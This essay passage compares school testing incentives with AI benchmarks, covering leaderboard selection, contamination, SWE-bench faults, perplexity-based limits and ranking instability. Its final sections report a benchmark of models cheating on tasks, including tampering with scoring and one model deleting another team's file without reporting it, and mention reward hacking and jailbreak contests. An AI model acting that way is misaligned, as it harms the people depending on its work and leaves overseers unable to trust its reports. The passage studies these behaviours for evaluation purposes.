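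Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how large a bonus the principal should offer for the measured task. For a teacher whose work on basic skills shows up in test scores and whose work on higher-level thinking doesn't, their answer is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the best bonus per point, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more work on the tested and untested skills. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each kind of work becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much more burdensome one kind becomes as the teacher does more of the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus if the test is noisy (a large $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (a large $r$).

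The new idea is in the numerator. If the two kinds of work don't compete, $C_{12}$ is zero and the untested skill drops out of the formula. If they do compete, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is one half, the numerator falls by half when the two skills are equally valuable. At that same ratio, the best bonus is negative when the untested skill is more than twice as valuable as the tested one. But if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the bonus should be larger than it would be for the tested skill alone.

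Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care or helpfulness. If the job is worthless without some care, any reward for punctuality leads the builder to put no time into care, whereas a builder on a fixed fee is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most teachers and builders.

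A ministry can follow this advice by not paying schools for results. Nobody can do the same for AI developers, because thousands of customers choose separately and any of them may look at the scores. Developers also earn money from customers who renew, though, and those customers know how the model behaves at work. The school in the example earned nothing from the untested skill, but an AI company that neglected everything outside the benchmarks would eventually lose business.

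### Grammar school budgets and coaching

In the best-known estimate of spending per pupil under the Tripartite System, the economist John Vaizey calculated in *The Costs of Education* (1958) that the average grammar school pupil received about 170% more resources a year than the average secondary modern pupil. At that ratio, if a fifth of pupils attended grammar schools and the rest secondary moderns, the grammar schools would have received about 40% of the money.

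Part of this difference was due to age. Grammar schools had sixth forms, where teachers with degrees taught small classes in laboratories and libraries, while most secondary modern pupils left at fifteen. The gap in spending between twelve-year-olds at the two kinds of school was probably smaller than Vaizey's average suggests. But the eleven-plus largely decided who would be in a sixth form at seventeen, so spending on older pupils also went mostly to those who had scored well at eleven.

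Families also invested in the test. In the early 1950s several British psychologists, including P. E. Vernon, measured how far preparation could raise a child's score on the intelligence paper. Average gains varied, but around ten IQ points was not unusual, and children made most of the gain within a few hours of preparation. Stephen Wiseman and Jack Wrigley found in 1953 that working through whole practice papers helped more than coaching in how to answer particular kinds of question. Children seem to have gained mainly by becoming familiar with the test.

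Ten points could easily decide a child's school. If an authority admits the top fifth, the cut-off is an IQ of about 113, and about 23% of children, more than win places, fall within ten points below it. A child who would have scored 105 gets in after gaining ten points, taking the place of a child who scored 114 without help. If every child gains ten points, the authority admits the same children as before and everyone has wasted the time they spent preparing. Psychologists therefore recommended giving all children a little practice, which made selection fairer but did not make the time spent practising any more useful.

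Coaching wastes effort differently from the teaching in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Basic arithmetic is valuable even if a school teaches too much of it, but skill at spotting the odd word out in a list of five has few uses after the examination. The grammar schools' extra money, by contrast, bought real teaching, and the research on borderline children found that a place there lengthened their education. Vaizey's figure alone can't establish that the extra money was too much, because that also depends on what an extra teacher would have done for the children in a secondary modern, which no experiment tested.

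### When the district changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard reported an unusually direct way to detect score inflation. A large American school district had used the same commercial test for several years, then replaced it with a competing one that covered similar material. Third-graders' average mathematics score immediately fell by about half a school year. Over the next four years it climbed back to its old level.

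The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes. These children were doing as well on the new test as earlier children had done on the old one, but they scored about half a school year lower on the old test than children had four years before. Teachers had apparently shifted their lessons from the content and format of the old test to those of the new one. An official who saw only the annual results would have reported four years of steady improvement.

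The children may have known different mathematics rather than less of it, since the two tests didn't cover exactly the same things. But parents and officials read the scores as a measure of mathematics in general, and on that reading the recovery was mostly inflation. The study covers only one district, but its result is worrying because the pressure on schools there, which came mainly from publishing results, was light by later standards.

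Stronger pressure can also change which children get help. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools after the city introduced rules that judged them by how many pupils reached a set standard. Scores rose for children in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, whom schools had little hope of bringing up to the standard. Schools seem to have helped the children whose improvement would count towards their results, whereas in Young's book the extra teachers go to the cleverest.

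### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can prepare for a test by building many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Developers there could withdraw a version without its score becoming public. The researchers combined records of two million votes with their own samples of the site. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers were not neutral, because they worked at Cohere, an AI company that had competed on the site and thought its model was shown too rarely.

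As in a laboratory's own tests, the best of 27 equally good versions owes its lead to luck. Chance puts any one version at least two standard errors above its true level about 2.3% of the time. The probability that this happens to at least one of 27 is

$$1 - 0.977^{27} \approx 0.47,$$

so the luckiest version is about as likely as not to be that far ahead. On average, the highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies 2.0 standard deviations above the middle. The developer that publishes this version's score will therefore make it look about two standard errors better than it is.

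Singh and colleagues measured the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other developers' models between them. Each rating had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high. Those 22 points would raise the predicted share of votes only from 50% to 53%, but they could move a model up several places.

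They also simulated the practice, but the simulation is a less useful guide to the size of the gain, because they give it as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so their work can't show how much Meta gained.

The site's operator, then called LMArena, replied in April 2025. It denied that a developer who chose to test fewer versions was treated unfairly, disputed several of the paper's counts, and pointed out that it published a score only for the model the developer released. It also rejected the simulation, arguing that a basketball league's best three-point shooter has a real record even though he comes from a large group of players.

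The comparison is fair if the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings typically differ from the average by ten points, and chance typically shifts each measured rating by another eleven. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then appear about 30 points above average, and about 13 of those points would be real. Votes cast after the release gradually remove the part due to luck, provided the site doesn't keep giving the old votes much weight. The operator's reply is therefore strongest on luck. It doesn't settle whether other developers knew they could do the same, and Singh and colleagues took the absence of academic laboratories as a sign that they didn't.

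The 13 points that remain bear on investment because they reflect what visitors to the site like, which may differ from what a hospital or a bank needs. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this risk by training models on the same amount of data but varying how much of it came from Arena. As the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions that closely tracks the site's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was small. This resembles the result in the district where scores rose on one mathematics test but not on the other.

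Some developers cannot prepare this way. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. Private testing widens the gap because each added version collects more of the visitors' questions. Cohere collected 5.9% of the questions with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

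The clearest case of effort spent on a leaderboard came in the same month as the paper. Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second. Meta disclosed in small print that the rating belonged to an experimental version, which it had optimised for conversation and which customers could not download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operator said that Meta had not interpreted the policy as it expected developers to, and the operator changed the rules. Meta denied training the models on test questions.

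The experimental version wrote long, chatty, enthusiastic answers, and voters evidently liked them. Some customers might have liked them too, but Meta didn't release that version, so the work improved its announcement but not its product. The experimental version's ranking also misled buyers more than picking the luckiest score among 27 equally good versions could have, because the fall from second to 32nd reflected a real difference between the experimental and released versions.

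### Fresh questions and remembered answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate AI scores. The natural check is a new test of the same skill, which Koretz and his colleagues also used. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept them private.

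Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to about eight percentage points, and several from the same families did so consistently. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more readily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination had exaggerated a real ability. The ImageNet retest similarly found lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

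A drop in scores on fresh questions is good evidence of inflation only if the new questions are no harder. The usual safeguard is to give both sets to people, or to models that can't have seen the old questions, and check whether they score equally well on each.

OpenAI had stronger reasons to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the set as a more reliable selection from an earlier benchmark, made after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it and recommended that others do the same. The research group Epoch AI now also marks the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

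The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The automated tests for 35.5% of the problems required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular name for a new function. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the problem description didn't mention, and the remaining faulty problems had other faults.

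The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI picked out, not to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which the leading models had nearly reached.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem's description didn't call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the developers of Django, the software in question, had added this setting in a later release. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over up to fifteen exchanges. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one when given only the problem's identification number.

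These faults make each other worse. A test that rejects good solutions lowers scores, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. Near the top of the scale, further gains therefore depend increasingly on memorization. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. A developer pursuing the last few points would have been investing in something close to recall of published code.

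OpenAI's conclusion that gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming goes somewhat further than its evidence. The company showed that models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points each model had gained from this. It also gave no evidence that anyone cheated. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. An AI company can get the same effect without intending to, because the problems came from public software projects and developers train on public code to make their models better programmers.

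### A limit based on one number

Developers want to raise their leaderboard scores, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a score that developers might have to keep from improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He argues that most of what AI models can do comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text.

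Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word (strictly, the token) that actually comes next, the loss over $N$ words and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

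Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well.

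Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of a composite index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had already drawn a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own graph. Pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those three years came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

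Kaplan's capability score is built from benchmarks. If reinforcement learning partly trains models for the kind of question used in benchmarks, some of the rise from 127 to 149 may be inflation. It is hard to argue that all of it is, since o3 could do many things that GPT-4o couldn't.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Goodhart's law is usually associated with schools or companies inflating their scores, but a limit gives them a reason to deflate them.

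His other objection is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a principal can encourage one task by making a competing task less rewarding. A limit on pretraining would unintentionally lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that the riskier kind of training because a model may learn to do whatever earns the reward rather than what its developers want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

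Companies might partly make up for a limit on pretraining by improving other methods. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models generally (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit could slow progress by half at most. But Ivanov's data come from a period without any limit. Once companies could no longer gain from pretraining, they would move people and computing power to other methods, which would then probably improve faster.

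Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so Kaplan's arguments work better against a simplified version of the proposal than against the original. Kaplan would add a measure of general capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, both men want to measure more of the tasks. They disagree mainly about how much the limits can rely on the task that is easiest to measure.

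### How much investment would be too much

In the example with ten units of effort, an even split was best only because the two skills were equally valuable. If the tested skill is three times as valuable, the value becomes $3\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$, and the best division is nine units for the tested skill and one for the other, worth 10. Putting all ten units into the tested skill is worth 9.49, only 5% less. An even split is worth 8.94, so insisting on balance would do more harm than pursuing only the score.

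Improvement can also spread from one skill to another. Suppose effort on the tested skill improves the untested skill half as much as direct effort would. The school then does best by putting all its effort into the tested skill. Benchmark scores have a strong general factor, as one would expect if improvement spreads this way, but the cause may instead be that large companies invest in every tested skill at once.

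Some of the investment in checkable tasks has produced very valuable results. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture, which is named after him and another computer scientist. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A proof-checking program has certified the proof, and human experts have worked through and understood it.

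Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for training on what can be checked. A program that checks a proof tests what mathematicians want, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly. A model can't raise its score with an invalid proof. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's automated tests, so passing those tests was much weaker evidence that a fix was good. Heavy investment is therefore easier to justify where the check is close to the goal.

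We still can't tell from the proof whether the money was well spent overall. It is one success, and people hear about it because it succeeded. Anthropic's model also learned from much besides checkable problems, and nobody has published an estimate of how much each kind of training contributed. Nobody knows what the same researchers and computers would have achieved on something else, such as a model that asks patients about symptoms they forgot to mention.

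In programming, there is already some evidence that extra money would achieve more if spent on something other than what is tested. In the formula that illustrated Demirer and colleagues' result, when AI effort is 2.8 times its old level and human effort is unchanged, a little more human effort adds about sixty times as much output as the same increase in AI effort. The formula's equal weights are an assumption, and human effort costs far more. Even so, a company in this position should probably prefer a model that makes code easier to review over one that writes more code.

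A developer could test this by training two versions of the same pretrained model further, spending the same amount on each. One would train on problems with automatic checks, and the other on something customers want but benchmarks leave out, such as code that is easy to review. The developer would then give both versions to the same customers for several months, without telling them which was which, and compare finished work, errors and the time people spent correcting them. If the second version helped customers more, the developer had been investing too much in checkable problems, at least at the margin. A better result for the first version would mean that the benchmarks had been a good guide to where to invest.

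An easier way to test for overinvestment is to see what happens after a benchmark is retired, when developers have less reason to train for it. If their models' scores on new problems of the same kind stop improving and customers notice no difference, the earlier investment was probably excessive, but it wasn't if customers' work suffers. For the schools of the 1950s, comparable evidence would come from education authorities that moved money from grammar schools to secondary moderns without changing how they selected children. A researcher could then compare what grammar school pupils lost with what secondary modern pupils gained.

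## Who sets the standard, and would several standards be better?

Developers build what the tests reward, so the people who write the tests influence what gets built. In Young's book, people selected by the tests run the ministry responsible for testing. The Chelsea Manifesto's remedy is to judge people by several qualities, with no agreed way of adding them up. Researchers have counted how many institutions supply AI's tests and examined the effects of combining several tests into one ranking.

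### Who writes the tests

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that more than half of 43,140 uses of public datasets in machine learning papers were of datasets from twelve elite institutions, most of them Western. Their data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue built by volunteers and Facebook AI Research. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last-named author of the paper that introduced it. The count covers more than benchmarks, because researchers use some of these datasets for training as well as testing.

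Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If researchers on some problem have $n$ datasets, use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and use the average dataset $\bar{x}$ times, the coefficient, corrected for small samples, is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient for dataset use is 0 if researchers in an area use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. With four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, it is 0.60. The median across research areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language research. When dataset use was grouped by the institutions that created the datasets, the coefficient had passed 0.80.

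A popular dataset can also become the standard for work it wasn't made for. Only about 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their models on datasets made for that purpose. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for a third of all uses. One of them was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft withdrew after a privacy controversy.

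Much of this concentration has ordinary causes. Researchers can compare results only if they use the same data, and large datasets are expensive to make. Some datasets require medical records or driving logs that few institutions have. Small laboratories also benefit when a rich one pays for data that everyone can use. Koch and colleagues accept all this, but they also suspect a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the institutions behind them gain standing because they already have it. This resembles the path dependence that worries Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li.

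Young's claim goes further, because in his book the people who control the standard are the people who did well on it. Koch and colleagues didn't examine whether the twelve institutions' models scored better on their own datasets, or whether those institutions steered research towards their own interests.

Newer studies suggest that researchers still converge on a few favourite datasets and methods. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers using a public dataset chose at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. *AgentExpt* (2025) covers 108,825 papers and found that the reuse rate for baselines, the existing methods researchers compare their own against, has stayed above 70% in recent years. Both studies measure reuse, so they can't show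 whether the same twelve institutions still supply the tests.

Companies produce several of the best-known recent tests. OpenAI wrote HealthBench and helped to make SWE-bench Verified, and Artificial Analysis chooses what goes into its own index. ARC-AGI is an exception, since a foundation runs it. Developers also often test the safety of their own models, and most public data on model safety come from these tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Examiner and candidate overlap more directly here than in Young's book, where the elite examined other people's children as well as its own.

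Getting a high score can also be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a sum few university laboratories could afford.

Writing a new test is much easier than getting people to use it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of safety benchmarks in which about 46% of the relevant ones dated from 2023, and another fifteen datasets came out in the first two months of 2024. Koch and colleagues found that most research areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but used their own less than the borrowed ones. They therefore doubt that rewarding researchers for making more datasets would be enough, and recommend substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to make good ones.

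### New tests for old

The people who write AI tests have to replace them often. The first version of ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The second version has the same format but harder rules. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on this version. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. By then, a third version was in use. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading models scored under 1%.

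AI benchmarks stop being useful so quickly that no developer can rely on an old score for long. In Young's story, by contrast, the computer Pamela is meant to be a permanent standard.

But a new test may reward the same ability as the old one. If it is only harder, every model's score falls and the order stays the same. The second version was mostly a harder test of the same skill, which let testers separate models that had tied on the first.

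The third version changed more. A grid puzzle comes with worked examples, but in the games a model has to experiment and remember what it learns. This is why the software that preserves a model's reasoning between moves affected the results so much.

Even so, all three versions test how well a model works out unfamiliar rules without special knowledge, not whether it admits uncertainty or treats a confused user patiently. Similarly, an education authority that set a harder reasoning paper every year would still have been selecting for reasoning. Replacing tests keeps top scorers from relying on old results, but the people who write the new tests still decide what counts as success. Developers also have some say. OpenAI had good reasons to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it was also a competitor of the developers it advised to drop the test.

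Education authorities could change their tests without ending selection, as Hertfordshire did when it dropped its intelligence test. Ending selection in most of the country took a political decision to move to comprehensive schools, and Kent still selects pupils.

An AI benchmark can lose its influence without any such decision, because customers and developers can stop looking at it. That may become harder as governments write benchmarks into law. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. If officials rely on a particular test, they will need a formal procedure to replace it, and companies will have a reason to lobby over its replacement.

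### Two tests and three winners

The Manifesto asks for more than a harder version of the same test, but anyone who has to choose must then find a way to combine different qualities. Suppose three models take two tests, one of coding and one of giving clear medical advice. Model A scores 90 and 50, B scores 70 and 72, and C scores 50 and 90. These are their weighted averages:

| Weight on coding / advice | A | B | C |
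|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 74 | 70.8 | 66 |
| 50 / 50 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| 40 / 60 | 66 | 71.2 | 74 |

Each model comes first under one of these weightings, with the same scores. B leads over the narrowest range, only when coding counts for between about 47% and 52% of the total, so a customer who chose equal weights because they seemed neutral would have picked one of the few weightings that favour it.

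A customer might still have a good reason to choose B. If the work requires both abilities at once, a serious weakness in either could spoil it, so the customer should compare each model's worse score, which is 70 for B and 50 for A. A weighted average hides this difference because A's excellent code offsets its poor advice.

Weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose the advice test is multiple choice with four options, and someone replaces a third of its answer key with random answers. Every model now gets about a quarter of those questions right. The advice scores become about 42 for A, 56 for B and 68 for C, which keeps the models in the same order on that test but shrinks the gaps between them by a third. With equal weights, A now leads with about 66, ahead of B with 63 and C with 59. The damaged answer key has the same effect on the ranking as moving the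 weights from 50/50 to 60/40.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, used this kind of damage to measure how stable a benchmark's ranking is. They took seven well-known benchmarks that average scores from several tasks. For each, an algorithm searched for the mixture of random answers that would change the overall ranking most without changing the order within any task. They then compared that change with how much the tasks disagreed about the models, on a scale from 0 (every task gives the same order) to 1 (the orders look random).

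| Benchmark | Tasks | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, and one of its 100 models moved about 85 places. Across the benchmarks, disagreement between tasks correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs of models that swapped places. Part of this close fit comes from two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with the same task repeated a hundred times and one with random scores. But the real benchmarks also show the pattern that the example with three models suggests. When tasks disagree, the order of the models depends on how the tasks are weighted, so changing the weights changes the order.

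The figures in the table show the worst case the algorithm could find, so they exaggerate what a customer is likely to see. In most of the experiments, the algorithm could change up to about 99% of a task's answers. This practically removes the task, and removing a task that measures something different ought to change the ranking. The results are more informative under a milder limit, which kept at least half of every task's answers unchanged. Even then, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs swapped, and one model moved through 45% of the range.

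Other benchmarks ignore the size of the scores and combine only the rankings from each task. For example, to rank models by accuracy, HELM compares every pair of models on every task and counts how many of these comparisons each model wins. Adding another model can change such a ranking, but random answers can't if they leave the order within each task unchanged.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Call the models P, Q and R, and let S be a newcomer:

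| Number of tasks | Order before S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first, models P and Q tie with ten wins each, and R has seven. Then S joins the ranking. Q beats S on all nine tasks but P beats it on only six, so Q leads P by 19 wins to 16. Adding S, a model nobody would buy, has broken the tie between the two best models, even though P, Q and R still rank in the same order on every task.

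The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting systems cannot avoid this kind of trouble, and Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models and must produce an overall ranking from any combination of task rankings. One might require that no single task always determines the result, that a model that beats another on every task also beats it overall, and that the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, no method based on rankings alone can meet all three conditions, and HELM's method fails the third.

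In their second experiment, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on eleven such benchmarks and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would reorder them. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved through half the possible range or more. On the image-generator benchmarks, that can be a move of only two places, because each covers 26 models and the top fifth is about five. The link between disagreement and instability was also weaker in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.61 for swapped pairs, perhaps because they had to estimate missing scores.

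Arrow's theorem doesn't cover weighted averages, since they use the scores themselves rather than only the rankings. Adding a fourth model wouldn't change the averages of A, B and C. But averages depend on whether ten points on one test are worth the same as ten points on another, which can't be determined from the tests.

A benchmark can avoid both problems if its tasks produce similar rankings, as the strong general factor in capability scores suggests many do. The overall ranking is then stable, but a customer learns little from each additional task because the tasks measure mostly the same thing.

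This instability arises only when someone combines the separate scores into one ranking, and it doesn't make the scores themselves less reliable. A model that beats another on every test ranks above it under any weights. But none of A, B and C beats another on both tests, so a customer who wants to rank them has to decide which ability matters more. The Chelsea group made the same point about the scientist and the porter.

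### The most capable model and the one that cheats least

Buyers of the leading models faced such a choice at the end of 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for capability, with a score of 65 on its index at the highest setting. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its test of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable in 4.1%, which put Fable behind four OpenAI models.

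*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model goes through 25 scenarios in eleven software environments, with five runs of every variant. Cheating means tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

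If each model had 500 independent runs, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% would be more than three standard errors, too large to be luck. But runs of the same scenario probably resemble one another. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A buyer should therefore look at where a model cheats as well as how often, because a weakness in one kind of task is easier to avoid than a general tendency to cheat.

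Safety itself has several measures on the tracker. Gray Swan also tests how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are three of the models with results on all three tests, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

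The models rank in the same order in every column, so a buyer who cared only about these three risks could rank them without choosing weights. The choice between Fable and Astra is harder because each beats the other on at least one measure.

Adding a safety score helps only if it measures something that the capability score doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The cheating test seems less open to this objection, since the most capable model on the Artificial Analysis index is not the one that cheats least. But the two measures are still related, since the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models.

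The tracker is another case of one organisation setting a standard. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run them and keep the questions private. Keeping the questions private protects the tests from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether every scenario is a fair test of cheating. Outsiders do contribute to one part of the process. Since September 2024, the company has held nineteen public contests, with more than a million dollars in prizes, in which participants try to break models' safeguards, and it uses their methods in its tests. This spreads the work of writing tests more widely than hiring more staff would.

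### Reporting several scores and acting on them

The second ranking has no effect if customers read both and still buy whichever model is at the top of the capability index. Similarly, an education authority that printed marks for kindness and courage beside the reasoning mark, but filled its grammar schools by the reasoning mark, would have changed nothing for the children. The Manifesto asked for common schools and enough good teachers, so it was evidently meant to achieve more than longer school reports.

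A company can choose how to weight several scores by working out what each is worth to it. Suppose it values a completed job at 1 and loses $c$ each time a model cheats without anyone noticing. At the tracker's rates, it would lose $0.033c$ more per job with Fable than with Astra. If each undetected cheat loses the company as much as a completed job is worth, Fable has to complete 3.3 more jobs in every hundred than Astra to be the better choice. If it loses ten times as much, Fable has to complete 33 more. The company would need a trial to measure its own rates, because its work may offer far fewer chances to cheat than the test does, and an index score is not a completion rate.

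A company could instead set a limit on cheating and choose the most capable model that meets it. With a limit of 5%, it would choose Fable, but with a limit of 4%, it would need another model. Fable's 4.1% is too close to the second limit to judge from one test, much as a single mark was too little to separate children on the borderline for a grammar school place. The Spens committee planned to look at other evidence in such cases, which would work here too.

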